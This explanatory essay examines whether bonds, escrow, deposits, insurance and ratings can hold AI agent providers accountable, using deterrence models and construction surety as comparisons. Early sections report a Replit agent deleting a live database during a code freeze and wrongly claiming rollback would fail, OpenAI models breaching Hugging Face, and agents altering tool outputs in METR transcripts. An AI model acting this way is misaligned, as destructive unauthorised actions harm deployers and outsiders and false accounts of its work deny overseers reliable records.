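# Can bonding, escrow and third-party ratings make AI agents accountable for their behavior?

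## What would bonds, escrow and ratings hold an AI agent to?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as making payments or changing code, with limited human direction. A provider builds or operates the agent and offers it to others. A deployer uses the agent and relies on its conduct. Deployers now give agents access to bank accounts, inboxes and live databases. Companies, researchers and insurers have proposed ways to hold somebody accountable for what the agents do. Most of the proposals borrow from older trades, in which builders post bonds, borrowers buy credit ratings and factories pay inspectors. Some put money at stake, which somebody loses if the agent does not behave as promised. Others give the buyer an independent assessment of the agent before anything goes wrong.

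A loss in July 2025 illustrates what these schemes would have to improve on. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, which sells a platform for building software with AI. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change on the live system. The agent's messages then wrongly stated that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable in a public post and promised a postmortem. He also wrote, in a passage NDTV quoted, "We'll refund him for the trouble."

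Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that this refund depended on Masad's goodwill. It also had little to do with the size of the loss, because a refund returns the price of the service, which would have been the same if the data had been permanently lost. A copy of Replit's Commercial Agreement dated February 26, 2026, seven months after the incident, makes payments non-refundable and limits the company's liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months.

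Lemkin was a customer, but an agent can also harm an outsider, meaning a person or firm that has no contract about the agent. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models were behind a breach of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion five days earlier and had reported it to law enforcement, without knowing whose agent was responsible. During those five days it did not know whom to ask for compensation. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent and, in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. If Hugging Face had wanted to claim compensation, it would have had to rely on the general law.

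### What a victim can recover today

The actuary James Li explains in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, and the law attributes their actions to their owners. An agent therefore cannot owe money, and any dispute is about which company or person pays. A deployer would first check its contract with the provider.

The standard contracts offer customers little compensation. OpenAI's May 2025 business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event, and they generally exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. The cap does not apply to gross negligence, willful misconduct or the company's duty to indemnify customers, which chiefly concerns claims that its services infringe someone's intellectual property. The version dated January 1, 2026 keeps the twelve-month limit, according to the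 contract tracker ConductAtlas, which last captured it in October. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of late November 2026, also limit its liability to twelve months' fees, including for claims of negligence and strict product liability, and they exclude compensation for lost data. If a deployer in Lemkin's position had a database that really was beyond recovery, that exclusion would rule out the main item in its claim, regardless of the cap.

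OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make customers responsible for the actions the company's agentic features take on their behalf, including purchases and payments. The terms also require customers to monitor their own accounts and take any error to the bank or payment provider.

Hua and colleagues, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, find three faults in this kind of recourse. It is slow and subjective because people have to review each claim. The compensation may not match the loss. And the claimant may need logs held by the provider, which is the party facing the claim. The agent's own account cannot replace those logs. They cite an investigation of the Hugging Face breach by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR found that agents had altered what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

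An outsider has signed no contract, so it isn't bound by any contractual cap, but it has no promise to enforce either. It would do best under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. On that view, claimants would have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard while the norms of reasonable practice are still forming. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, is less worried about the opacity of the models, because if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the event without examining the software.

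Even after fault is established, any of several parties might have to pay, including the company that made the model, the one that hosted it, the one that turned it into an agent and the user who set the task. Courts may let a claimant pursue more than one. Li describes a July 2024 ruling in which a California district court let a discrimination suit over Workday's hiring software proceed, reasoning that both Workday and the employer using the software could be directly liable. In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive takes effect in December 2026, and Axios expects it to make it easier for people to seek compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. In the United States, more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident. That could lead to enforcement under consumer-protection, privacy or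 computer-crime law, which is separate from compensating Hugging Face.

### A $40,000 mistake

In a hypothetical case, a furniture maker owes a timber supplier $40,000 and pays a provider $500 a month for a purchasing agent. The provider has promised that the agent will pay only companies on an approved list. The agent sends the $40,000 to an unlisted company with a name similar to the supplier's, and that company empties its account the same day. The furniture maker still owes the supplier $40,000. If the provider's liability is capped at twelve months of fees, the furniture maker could recover at most $6,000 from it, or 15% of the loss, and only after showing that the provider was liable.

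Each of the proposed arrangements gives a different answer to who pays, who decides and who receives.

| Arrangement | Who puts up the money | Who decides | Who receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | An outside guarantor, which then bills the provider | The guarantor, or a court if the parties disagree | The deployer that the bond names |
| Escrow | The deployer, as the buyer of the timber | The escrow holder, under conditions agreed beforehand | The supplier, or the deployer if the conditions fail |
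| Deposit | The provider, in advance | A verifier or a computer program | Usually the deployer that proves a violation |
| Insurance | The insurer, out of the premiums it collects | The insurer, under the wording of the policy | The policyholder, or someone the policyholder harmed |
| Rating or certificate | Whoever pays the assessor's fee, often the provider | The assessor, before any loss | Nobody receives money; buyers receive a judgment |

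A surety bond involves three parties. The surety, usually an insurance company, promises to compensate the protected party (here the furniture maker) if the bonded party (the provider) fails to perform. The furniture maker files a claim, and the surety investigates whether the provider broke its promise about the approved list. If so, the surety pays up to the bond limit. With a limit of $25,000, the furniture maker is still $15,000 short. The provider has signed an indemnity agreement to repay whatever the surety pays out, so the provider bears the $25,000 unless it is insolvent, in which case the surety bears it. This duty to repay is the main difference between a bond and insurance, and people who talk about "insuring" agents with bonds tend to blur it.

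With escrow, a third party holds money and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. Suppose the agent had paid the furniture maker's $40,000 into escrow, to be released once delivery of the timber was confirmed. The wrong company would have delivered no timber, so the money would have come back. Escrow can prevent a loss that the other arrangements would only compensate for afterwards, but this depends entirely on the release condition. If the escrow holder releases the money when an invoice matches, and the agent has matched the wrong one, the $40,000 is still lost. The provider loses nothing in either case.

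A deposit is the provider's own money, locked in advance and forfeited if a violation is proven. Slashing is the automatic forfeiture of part or all of it. Both terms are common in blockchain proposals. A third party often holds the deposit in escrow, which is one reason people confuse deposits with escrow. The furniture maker would have to prove only that a payment went to a company not on the list, which a program can check. Hua and colleagues' design includes this type of promise. However, the provider sets the payout when it makes the promise, before anyone knows the loss, so if the payout is $5,000, the furniture maker gets $5,000 no matter how much it lost.

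Insurance moves the loss to an underwriter, a company that assesses the risk, prices it and agrees to bear it for a premium. The payout depends heavily on who bought the policy. If the furniture maker has its own cover for mistaken payments, the insurer pays it the $40,000, minus any share the policy leaves with the customer, unless an exclusion for AI applies. If the provider has bought liability cover, the insurer pays what the provider legally owes, which the contract has already limited to $6,000. A provider can therefore advertise a policy worth millions even if its customers could claim little of it. Insurance for agents is also hard to price. Li notes that agents leave thin audit trails and do not behave the same way each time, so an underwriter has trouble establishing what happened in past losses, let alone estimating how often to expect new ones.

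A rating is a third party's graded opinion of an agent or its provider, and a certificate is a third party's statement that a system or company met a stated set of requirements. Neither returns any of the $40,000, but either could have informed the furniture maker's choice of agent. If it had seen a poor grade for payment controls, it might have chosen another provider or kept a person in charge of every transfer above $1,000. A good grade might have led it to choose this provider or let the agent make large transfers unsupervised, which would have made the loss more likely.

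### Deterring, compensating, informing

"Accountable" has at least three meanings in these proposals. A scheme may deter bad conduct by making the company that could have prevented it pay for being careless. It may compensate the victim. Or it may help a deployer judge, before buying, how reliable an agent is and how much to trust it with.

A scheme can do one of these jobs and fail at the others. If an insurer charges careful and careless providers the same premium, victims are compensated but providers have no reason to improve. A deposit that goes to a public fund on forfeiture could push a provider to check every payee, but it would leave the furniture maker $40,000 out of pocket. A bond with a limit of $5,000 would do little to compensate the victim or strain the provider's budget, but a buyer might still find it informative, because a surety looked at the provider's finances and was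 willing to back it. Hua and colleagues expect providers to also offer deposits as a guarantee of trustworthiness, which buyers might come to require before they purchase.

Deterrence has to work on companies and the people who run them, because an agent has no assets to lose. The law professor Noam Kolt (2026) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of controlling a human representative (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might not be effective for software that makes uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. A $25,000 bill can still lead the provider's managers to add a check that compares each payee with the approved list. Companies sometimes make such changes without a bill. Fortune reported that Replit responded to Lemkin's complaint by automatically separating development and live databases and improving rollback. Embarrassment seems to have moved the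 company, since it had little money at stake. But Lemkin had an audience, which a furniture maker with the same complaint probably would not have.

Outsiders are worse off on two of the three counts. A bond or deposit that OpenAI had promised only to its customers would have paid Hugging Face nothing. A certificate would not have helped Hugging Face decide whether to deal with the agent, because it never made that decision. Its protection depended on how careful OpenAI was, and a payment scheme could have made OpenAI more careful only if it had put enough of OpenAI's own money at risk for harm to outsiders.

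## When does money at risk change a company's behavior?

The amount of money that must be at risk to change a company's behavior depends on what the company might do wrong. It might deliberately break a promise for profit, or it might cause an accident because it did not pay for a precaution. Economists have analyzed both cases since the 1970s, mostly for police officers, factories and drivers, and their arithmetic applies to providers of AI agents with little change.

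### Deliberate misconduct

Suppose the provider of the furniture maker's purchasing agent promises that one of its employees will check every payment above $10,000. If it quietly dropped the check, it would save $30,000 a year in wages. Call this gain g. The provider has also posted a deposit B, which it loses if somebody detects the breach and proves it. Call the chance of that p. By cheating, the provider gains g for certain and loses p × B on average, so a provider that cares only about money will keep its promise if

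p × B ≥ g

If a company would gain $30,000 from a breach that has a one-in-four chance of coming to light, the deposit must be at least $120,000, four times the gain, to deter it. If the chance is one in a hundred, the deposit must be at least $3 million.

In theory, a big enough deposit can make up for poor detection. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* points out that governments can follow this reasoning only so far, because fairness and constitutional limits require a punishment to fit the crime. Private contracts face a similar limit, since common-law courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty far above any plausible loss. Deterrence therefore still depends on p, the chance of detection, and there are reasons to worry that p is low for AI agents. Kolt doubts that software acting at such speed can be monitored effectively. METR found that agents had altered what their tools returned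 in some transcripts, and a deployer may have no proof other than the log.

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, modeled how to deter officials from taking bribes. Dismissal deters nobody if a corrupt official can move to another job at the same pay. Their model therefore sets wages over two periods so that a dismissed official loses money, with the amount depending on the size of the bribe and the chance of detection. The government can recover the cost of the higher wages by charging an entrance fee for the job, which works as a bond. The official pays the fee at the start, earns it back through the higher wages, and loses whatever hasn't been earned back if dismissed.

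### Accidents

Nobody at Replit stood to gain from the deletion of Lemkin's database. In a case like that, a bond has to persuade the provider to spend money on a precaution. Let c be the cost of the precaution, q₀ the failure rate without it and q₁ the failure rate with it. Without the precaution, the provider expects to forfeit q₀ × p × B. With it, the provider pays c and expects to forfeit q₁ × p × B. The precaution is worth buying if

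(q₀ − q₁) × p × B ≥ c

Suppose an agent's failure would cost its deployer $1 million, and the provider could cut the yearly failure rate from 2% to 0.5% with a safeguard costing $9,000 a year. The safeguard would prevent $15,000 of expected harm a year (1.5% of $1 million), so it is well worth its cost to the two companies together. But if the provider has posted a $500,000 bond and the deployer has an 80% chance of proving its claim after a failure, the safeguard saves the provider only $6,000 a year in expected forfeits (1.5% × 0.8 × $500,000), and the provider doesn't buy it. A $1 million bond raises that saving to $12,000, which is enough for the provider to invest.

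The provider adopts the safeguard once the bond reaches $750,000. Even the $1 million bond is not enough if the chance of proof falls below 60%, and it is too small to make the provider take every worthwhile precaution. A safeguard that cost $13,000 and prevented the same $15,000 of harm would save the provider only $12,000, so the provider would not adopt it. The provider's savings would equal the harm prevented if the bond were the full harm from a failure divided by the chance of proof, or $1.25 million.

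All of this assumes the provider knows its failure rates. If it believes the agent fails 1% of the time when the true figure is 2%, the safeguard seems to save only $4,000 under the $1 million bond, and the provider doesn't adopt it. A larger bond could overcome the mistake, but nobody would know how much larger to make it. For a new kind of agent with a short record, not knowing the failure rate may be a more serious problem than the size of the bond.

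### Companies that cannot pay

Both conditions treat B as money the provider would really lose. A court can order a provider to pay $1 million, but if the provider owns $100,000, that is all the claimant can collect. Such a company is judgment-proof: it owns too little to pay for the harm it may cause. The effect on behavior begins before any accident. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that an injurer with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly as it would treat one of $30,000. Its choice of how much care to take comes down to minimizing

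x + q(x) × min(y, h)

where x is the cost of care, q(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, y the injurer's assets and h the harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the formula in this form (with a different letter for the chance of an accident), and proves that when assets are smaller than the harm, care falls as assets fall.

The company takes too little care, and it also enters businesses it should stay out of. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spends too little on safety. The provider with $100,000 is in the same position. At the failure rates above, its agent causes $20,000 of expected harm a year, of which the provider expects to pay $1,600. It would launch the agent for a profit of $5,000, but it would not then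 buy the $9,000 safeguard, because the safeguard would save it only $1,200.

A liability cap has the same effect as small assets, even if the company is rich. If the contract limits the provider's liability to $6,000 in fees, the safeguard saves the provider $72 a year for that customer. A safeguard usually protects many customers at once, but the provider would need 125 of them to recover the $9,000 cost, even though the safeguard is worth buying to protect just one customer.

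A bond changes a company's behavior most when the company could otherwise legally avoid paying for the harm it causes. Aghakazemjourabbaf and Insley (2020), in *Leaving your tailings behind*, modeled a mining firm that has to clean up its waste. A bond for the full cost of cleanup did not change the firm's decisions if it could not go bankrupt, but a firm that could go bankrupt and had posted no bond produced too much waste. A $1 million deposit should likewise most affect a provider with few assets or a low liability cap, and have little effect on a wealthy one that already owes its customers full compensation.

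Money at risk cannot help if nobody finds out who caused the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who escape detection from injurers who cannot pay, two problems that legal scholars had often treated as one. The distinction matters for the deterrence conditions because an injurer who escapes detection has a low p, while one who cannot pay has a low B. During the five days when Hugging Face did not know whose agent had broken into its systems, the problem was a low p, and no deposit from OpenAI, however large, would have solved it.

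The terms of the bond matter as well as its size. A company that took proper care owes nothing under a negligence rule, whereas under strict liability a precaution only makes a payout less likely. The negligence rule therefore gives the company a stronger reason to take care, and Shavell finds that the judgment-proof problem is less pronounced under it. A bond could follow either rule. If the provider forfeited the money only when the agent failed and the safeguard was missing, buying the safeguard would remove the whole expected forfeit of 2% × 0.8 × B, and a bond of $562,500 would be enough to make the provider invest, compared with $750,000 before. But somebody would have to establish whether the safeguard was running when the agent failed, and the deployer would receive nothing for a failure that happened despite the safeguard.

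Shavell argues against requiring every provider to hold assets equal to the worst harm it could do. A chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of damage, but because accidents are rare, its expected damage might be only about $100,000. A rule demanding $2 million in assets would keep out firms that would gladly pay the $100,000 and might well operate with tolerable care. For this reason, the best requirement in the 2005 model is always somewhat below the full harm. Shavell also considers making a richer party liable if it has some control over the injurer. For a small provider, that party could be the company whose model the agent runs on.

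### Future profits as a bond

A company that has put up no money may still lose future business if it cheats. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when this threat is enough to keep a seller honest if no court will enforce the contract. In their model, a seller can promise high quality, deliver the minimum and keep the extra profit, but only once, because all customers hear about it and none of them buys from the seller on trust again.

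A seller may cheat even if every customer hears about it. If competition has pushed the price down to the bare cost of good work, the seller earns nothing extra by continuing and loses nothing when its customers leave, so it will always cheat. Customers have to pay more than the bare cost, and the seller stays honest if the present value of those extra profits exceeds the gain from cheating once. At an interest rate of 5% a year, with customers buying once a year, cheating would be worthwhile only if it earned more than 21 times the yearly profit from honest work. Klein and Leffler call the extra payment a kind of "protection money". They also explain why sellers spend it on things such as a costly sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. These are worth little to anybody else, so the seller loses them if its customers leave, and they serve as collateral that customers can see.

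Future profits can therefore make up for a small bond. The provider with a $500,000 bond declined the safeguard, but if a proven failure would also cost it future profits worth $250,000, it has $750,000 at stake and the safeguard just pays for itself. Companies probably keep many of their promises for this reason. Klein and Leffler cite 1963 research by Macaulay, who found that firms rarely relied on formal contracts or legal threats in dealing with each other. Firms kept their promises mainly because they could lose future business, though Klein and Leffler call the evidence for this sketchy.

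Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful for agents. Customers must know which firm they are dealing with, and a firm they have abandoned must not be able to start again under another name, which is hard to ensure with software. When some customers are new or forgetful, cheating becomes more profitable and the premium needed to deter it rises. The firm must also expect to stay in business. If everyone knows when it will close, it will cheat in the last period whatever the premium. Customers who expect this will not pay extra in that period, so the firm has no future premium to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain closing date avoids this complete collapse, but a start-up with four months of cash left has little reason to protect its profits in year three.

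This mechanism helps outsiders less than it helps customers. OpenAI's customers lost no data when its models broke into Hugging Face, and it is not obvious that many would leave OpenAI because Hugging Face was harmed.

### Cash, proof and false claims

Reputation is weakest for new and struggling providers, so they most need to post real money, but they are also the least able to do so. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy 1991, published in *Ecological Economics* in 1993) draws on labor economics research about bonds that workers might post against shirking to look for weaknesses in bonds against pollution. It concentrates on three limits: liquidity constraints, legal restrictions and moral hazard.

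Liquidity matters because a bond ties up the provider's cash. In the worked case, the safeguard produces a net benefit of $6,000 a year ($15,000 of harm prevented, less its cost of $9,000). Suppose the provider locks up $1 million to make its promise believable, and the money earns one percentage point less than it would have earned in the business. That costs $10,000 a year, which is more than the $6,000 benefit. The deposit looks better if it backs several promises at once, or if the provider can keep it in an account that pays a decent return. A provider that does not have $1 million cannot post it at all. In *Environmental pollution control under alternative incentive structures*, Govindasamy names lack of cash as a major reason why bonds are unattractive in farming.

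Govindasamy adds that a bond requires somebody to monitor each firm individually. Farm runoff, the main example Shogren and colleagues use, shows why this is difficult. The pollution in a river may come from dozens of fields, so a regulator who can measure the total may still not know whose bond to take. A deployer could face much the same problem when agents from several providers work on the same database. The parties will then argue about proof, and every argument the deployer loses lowers p.

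The moral hazard in this list is that the party holding the bond can keep the money by falsely declaring that the other party failed to perform. Govindasamy calls it "government moral hazard" because the state holds pollution bonds. A deployer that would receive a provider's deposit has the same temptation. Suppose a false claim costs $15,000 to bring and succeeds 2% of the time. With a $500,000 bond, the claim brings in $10,000 on average, which is less than it costs, so a dishonest deployer would not bring it. With a $1 million bond, it brings in $20,000 on average. The larger bond that persuaded the provider to buy the safeguard therefore also makes false claims profitable for the deployer.

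The deployer of an AI agent could provoke a real violation instead of lying about what happened, because it often writes the agent's instructions and controls the data the agent sees. For example, it could remove a supplier from the approved list a minute before the agent pays it.

False claims also weaken the bond's effect on the provider. If an honest provider still has a chance f of losing its deposit, then honesty reduces the risk only from p to f, and the condition for deliberate misconduct becomes

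(p − f) × B ≥ g

In the example of the dropped payment check, with p at 25% and f at 5%, the deposit has to rise from $120,000 to $150,000. The larger deposit then gives people more to gain from making false claims.

One remedy is to send forfeited money to a public fund. The deployer then has no reason to invent a breach, but it also has little reason to report a real one, so p falls. Becker and Stigler's second proposal instead makes enforcers partners of the victims in claiming compensation, which gives them a reason to look for violations. *The Private Enforcement of Law*, by Landes and Posner, describes this scheme as one in which a successful private enforcer keeps the fine and an unsuccessful one pays the defendant's legal expenses. A similar rule would help here. If the deployer had to pay $50,000 toward the provider's legal costs whenever its claim failed, it would lose about $44,000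 on average by making the false claim against the $1 million bond. But honest deployers with weak evidence would hesitate too, and a furniture maker with a $40,000 loss might not risk a claim.

### Using a surety's or an insurer's money

A surety or an insurer can ease the shortage of cash, because the provider pays a yearly premium instead of locking up the full sum. But the money at risk then belongs to somebody else, and the provider may have no more reason to be careful than it had without a bond, unless the surety or insurer monitors it, sets the premium according to its risk, or recovers the payout from it afterward. A surety's indemnity agreement is meant to allow that recovery.

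In the worked case, a premium that just covers expected payouts on $1 million would be $16,000 a year without the safeguard and $4,000 with it. If the insurer can see the safeguard and charges accordingly, the provider saves $12,000 a year by installing it, the same as if its own $1 million were at stake.

| Who bears the loss on the $1 million | What the safeguard saves the provider | Does it spend the $9,000? |
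|---|---|---|
| An insurer that charges the same premium with or without the safeguard | $0 | No |
| An insurer that checks for the safeguard and lowers the premium | $12,000 | Yes |
| A surety that recovers its payout from a provider with at least $1 million | $12,000 | Yes |
| A surety that recovers what it can from a provider with $300,000 | $3,600 | No |

The last row shows the judgment-proof problem again. Having to repay the surety disciplines a provider only up to the value of what it owns, so with a poorly funded provider the surety has to rely on monitoring and pricing. Feess and Hege, in *Environmental Harm and Financial Responsibility*, reach a related result in a model where monitoring is possible but expensive. In their model, ordinary strict liability and lender liability both leave care too low. Mandatory cover, provided by either an insurer or a lender's guarantee, can lead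 to the efficient level of care under certain conditions.

Insurance can make a poor company more careful than it would be without insurance, if the insurer can observe how careful the company is. Shavell's 2005 paper gives the example of a person with $100,000 in assets who could cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100 to that person. With $500,000 of insurance and a premium that depends on how careful the person is, the same reduction is worth $500. If the insurer can't observe how careful the person is, insurance removes the fear of liability, and paying the premium leaves the person with less to lose.

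Companies with few assets may not buy such cover voluntarily. If the injurer with $30,000 insured itself for $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that its victims would otherwise bear. A law or a customer can require cover, but in Shavell's 1986 model, injurers with compulsory full insurance take no care if insurers can't observe what they do. A utility worth $200 million with a compulsory $1 billion policy might skip safety inspections that it would have paid for if its own $200 million were at risk.

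Much therefore depends on what an insurer can observe. Shavell expects insurers to handle safety devices well, since they can verify them easily, and to handle conduct badly, such as how thoroughly a utility trains its operators. AI agents involve both. An insurer could test whether a provider's software blocks payments to companies that are not on the approved list, but would find it much harder to check whether the employee who reviews large payments reads them before approving them.

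## How does construction surety work, and how well?

Construction sureties use all three ways of keeping a company careful when somebody else's money is at risk: they check the contractor before they issue a bond, charge weaker contractors more, and can recover what they pay out. The United States first required bonds on federal construction in 1894, according to *Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2018). The current law, the Miller Act, dates from 1935, and every state has a similar one.

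### Three bonds for one building

Suppose a contractor offers to renovate a federal courthouse for $10 million. With its offer, it submits a bid bond, which guarantees that it will sign the contract at that price if it wins. PolicyRisk (2026) puts the typical bond at 20% of the bid, or $2 million here. If the contractor won but refused to sign, and the next bid was $10.4 million, the agency could claim the $400,000 difference.

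Before work starts, the contractor must supply a performance bond. Under the bond, the surety is liable to the agency if the contractor does not do the job as agreed. The bond limit is normally the full contract price. John Mattox, of the law firm Schoonover & Moriarty, notes that the limit rises if a change order raises the price.

The third bond, the payment bond, covers subcontractors and suppliers. On a private project, an unpaid supplier can place a lien on the building, which is a legal claim against the property. Federal buildings are not subject to liens, so NASBP's *Exempt the Miller Act from periodic threshold increases* (2025), a brief from the association of companies that sell surety bonds, calls the payment bond the only source of payment protection for subcontractors and suppliers. These firms have no contract with the agency, so the payment bond is also an example of a guarantee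 that protects parties other than the buyer.

The law requires performance and payment bonds on federal construction contracts above $150,000. For contracts between $35,000 and $150,000, the official in charge chooses two or more other forms of payment protection, according to *28.102-1 General* (2026) in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing.

### Why a surety resembles a lender

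A surety decides whether to back the contractor much as a bank decides on a loan. A digest of transit law from the National Academies Press summarizes the surety's criteria as credit, capacity and character. In a review the trade calls prequalification, the surety checks whether the contractor has enough capital to survive a bad month, the staff and experience to do this job on top of its other work, and a record of keeping its promises. A contractor with a sound balance sheet could still be refused a bond if it already had more work than its crews could handle.

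The digest puts the premium at usually 0.5% to 2% of the contract price, while Giuffrida and Rovigatti put it at 0.5% to 3%. At 1%, the courthouse bonds would cost $100,000. The contractor adds the premium to its bid, so one that sureties consider risky has to bid higher and is less likely to win. An agency cannot save much by asking for a smaller bond, because sureties assess the risk and set the premium based on the full value of the contract.

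The contractor's owners often have to sign the indemnity agreement personally. If the company cannot repay the surety, the surety can pursue the owners' savings and property, which removes some of the protection of limited liability. Owners who could lose their homes have more reason to keep the project going than if only the company's assets were at risk.

The premium also has a different purpose from an insurance premium. A car insurer expects some crashes and charges all its drivers enough to pay for them. vLex's *SIC 6351 Surety Insurance*, an industry profile, explains that a surety in theory expects no losses if it has vetted the contractor properly, and that its premium is mainly a fee for service. In practice sureties do lose money, because contractors that default often cannot repay them.

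With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the agency on demand, usually without proof of a default, and the contractor pledges liquid assets to the bank in return. The bank only needs to know that those assets would cover the payment, so unlike a surety, it has no reason to check whether the contractor can do the work. Similarly, a deposit from an AI agent's provider shows that the provider had the money, but not that anyone examined the agent.

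### A default on a $10 million contract

Suppose the courthouse contractor runs out of cash and stops work when the agency has paid it $6 million and still holds the other $4 million. The agency declares the contractor in default and makes a claim on the performance bond. The surety then investigates whether the contractor really is in default and what work remains.

If the surety accepts the claim, it has four choices. It can finance the original contractor by advancing it money or, as the law firm Williams Kastner explains, by paying its subcontractors and suppliers. That makes sense if the contractor is competent and needs, say, $800,000 to get through a cash shortage. The surety can also take over the project and hire somebody to complete it, or offer the agency a replacement contractor. Or it can pay the agency, up to the bond limit, and leave it to get the project finished.

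In this case the surety decides the contractor cannot be rescued and finds another firm to finish the work for $5.5 million. The agency contributes the $4 million it has not yet spent. The surety also owes $700,000 to subcontractors whom the original contractor never paid.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of finishing the courthouse | $5,500,000 |
| Contract money the agency still holds | −$4,000,000 |
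| Unpaid subcontractors and suppliers | $700,000 |
| Investigation and legal costs | $200,000 |
| **Surety's total outlay** | **$2,400,000** |
| Recovered from the contractor and its owners | −$900,000 |
| **Surety's final loss** | **$1,500,000** |

The agency gets its courthouse for the agreed $10 million, although late. The surety earned a $100,000 premium, and sureties typically spend about half their premiums on expenses, which leaves about $50,000. It therefore needs what remains from 30 bonds of this size to cover the default. If it had recovered nothing under the indemnity agreement, it would need 48.

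With a letter of credit for 10% of the contract, the top of the usual range, the agency could have collected $1 million almost immediately. But it would have been $500,000 short of the cost of completion and would have had to find the new contractor itself. The subcontractors would have had no guarantee of their $700,000.

A surety's investigation takes time and may end in a refusal. The surety may argue that the contractor was not in default, or that the agency did not follow the required steps. In *Scollick v Narula Legal Analysis*, the insurance lawyer Frank Tanzola stresses that federal rules set conditions for terminating a contractor and for triggering the surety's duty to pay. The agency and the contractor also need the surety's consent before they change the contract. If the agency had paid $7 million for work worth $6 million, the surety could object to covering the $1 million difference.

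An article in the UK's Local Government Lawyer warns that councils face procedural and evidential hurdles, that claims can be slow and expensive, and that the surety has no incentive to pay. The last point is a little too strong, since a surety that never paid would lose customers, but this pressure is limited because the contractor chooses the surety. An agency with a good claim can still spend months in dispute while the project is unfinished.

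The lawsuit that Tanzola analyzes also tested what a surety must do with what it learns about a contractor. A whistleblower argued that sureties owed the government money because they had bonded a contractor that allegedly used fraud to win contracts reserved for certain small businesses. In July 2022 a federal judge unsealed an opinion dismissing all claims against the insurance defendants. The Government Contractor (2022), a legal newsletter, notes that the Miller Act does not require sureties to tell the government what their checks found. An agency can therefore know that a surety was willing to issue a bond without ever learning about any doubts the surety had.

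### Do bonded projects turn out better?

The surety industry's main evidence is EY's *The economic value of surety bonds* (2025), a summary of a study first published in November 2022. The Surety & Fidelity Association of America (SFAA), the sureties' trade association, commissioned it. EY reports that unbonded projects may be up to ten times as likely to default as bonded ones, and that completing them after a default costs 85% more. It concludes that bonds generally save owners money even after premiums.

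EY simulated portfolios of 10,000 projects rather than counting defaults on comparable bonded and unbonded projects. The study's lead author, Bob Carroll, described the method in a webinar, Travelers Institute's *Surety Protects* (2023). The simulation used SFAA's figures on premiums and defaults and assumed that unbonded projects default 2.5, 5 or 10 times as often as bonded ones. The lower two ratios drew on census data about businesses, and the highest came from a Canadian model. The 85% came from interviews with specialists in defaults. EY also surveyed owners and developers and received 100 responses, according to SFAA (2023). A simulation that assumes more defaults without bonds will show that bonds save money, so the result depends on whether the ratios are right. SFAA has used the study in lobbying. Its president said in the webinar that SFAA had shown Illinois policymakers that a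 higher bonding threshold would cost the state between $85 million and more than $300 million.

Even if the ratio of ten is right, bonds may prevent fewer than nine in ten defaults, because sureties may be turning away the riskier contractors. Suppose 80 of 100 contractors default on 1% of their projects and the other 20 default on 10%, and sureties accept only the first 80. Contractors would then default ten times as often on unbonded projects as on bonded ones, even if bonds made no contractor more careful. EY acknowledges in a footnote that riskier private projects may have trouble getting bonds and that its analysis does not account for this.

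Selection is still useful to a buyer. An agency that could not tell the two groups apart and picked contractors at random would face a default rate of 2.8%. Requiring a bond would cut that to 1%, but only by excluding 20 contractors who would have completed 90% of their projects without defaulting.

Giuffrida and Rovigatti provide better evidence because they studied a change in the law. On October 1, 2010, the government raised the Miller Act threshold from $100,000 to $150,000, so construction contracts between those amounts no longer needed bonds. The change also freed contracts of that size from many of the government's own checks. To separate the two effects, they compared construction with other services, which lost the government checks but had never needed bonds. They also used contracts above $150,000, where the rules stayed the same, to account for general trends.

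Across 98,089 contracts, they estimated that removing the bond requirement worsened performance by 9% on time and 4.2% on cost. Their measure divides the planned time or cost by the actual one, so a job planned for 100 days that takes 125 scores 0.8. The journal version, *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement* (2022), puts the benefit of bonding at 10.5% for delays and 3.7% for extra costs. After subtracting the premiums, they calculate a saving of about 4% of the federal construction budget.

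These results are less solid than they look. In the 2018 version, the estimated effect of bonds is close to zero without an adjustment for differences between the government offices that awarded the contracts. With contracts below $100,000 as the comparison group instead, the effect on delays shrinks by more than half and is no longer statistically significant, although the effect on costs grows. The contracts that lost their bonds were worth less than $150,000, so the results may have little bearing on a $10 million courthouse. Still, this is much stronger evidence than a simulation paid for by the industry.

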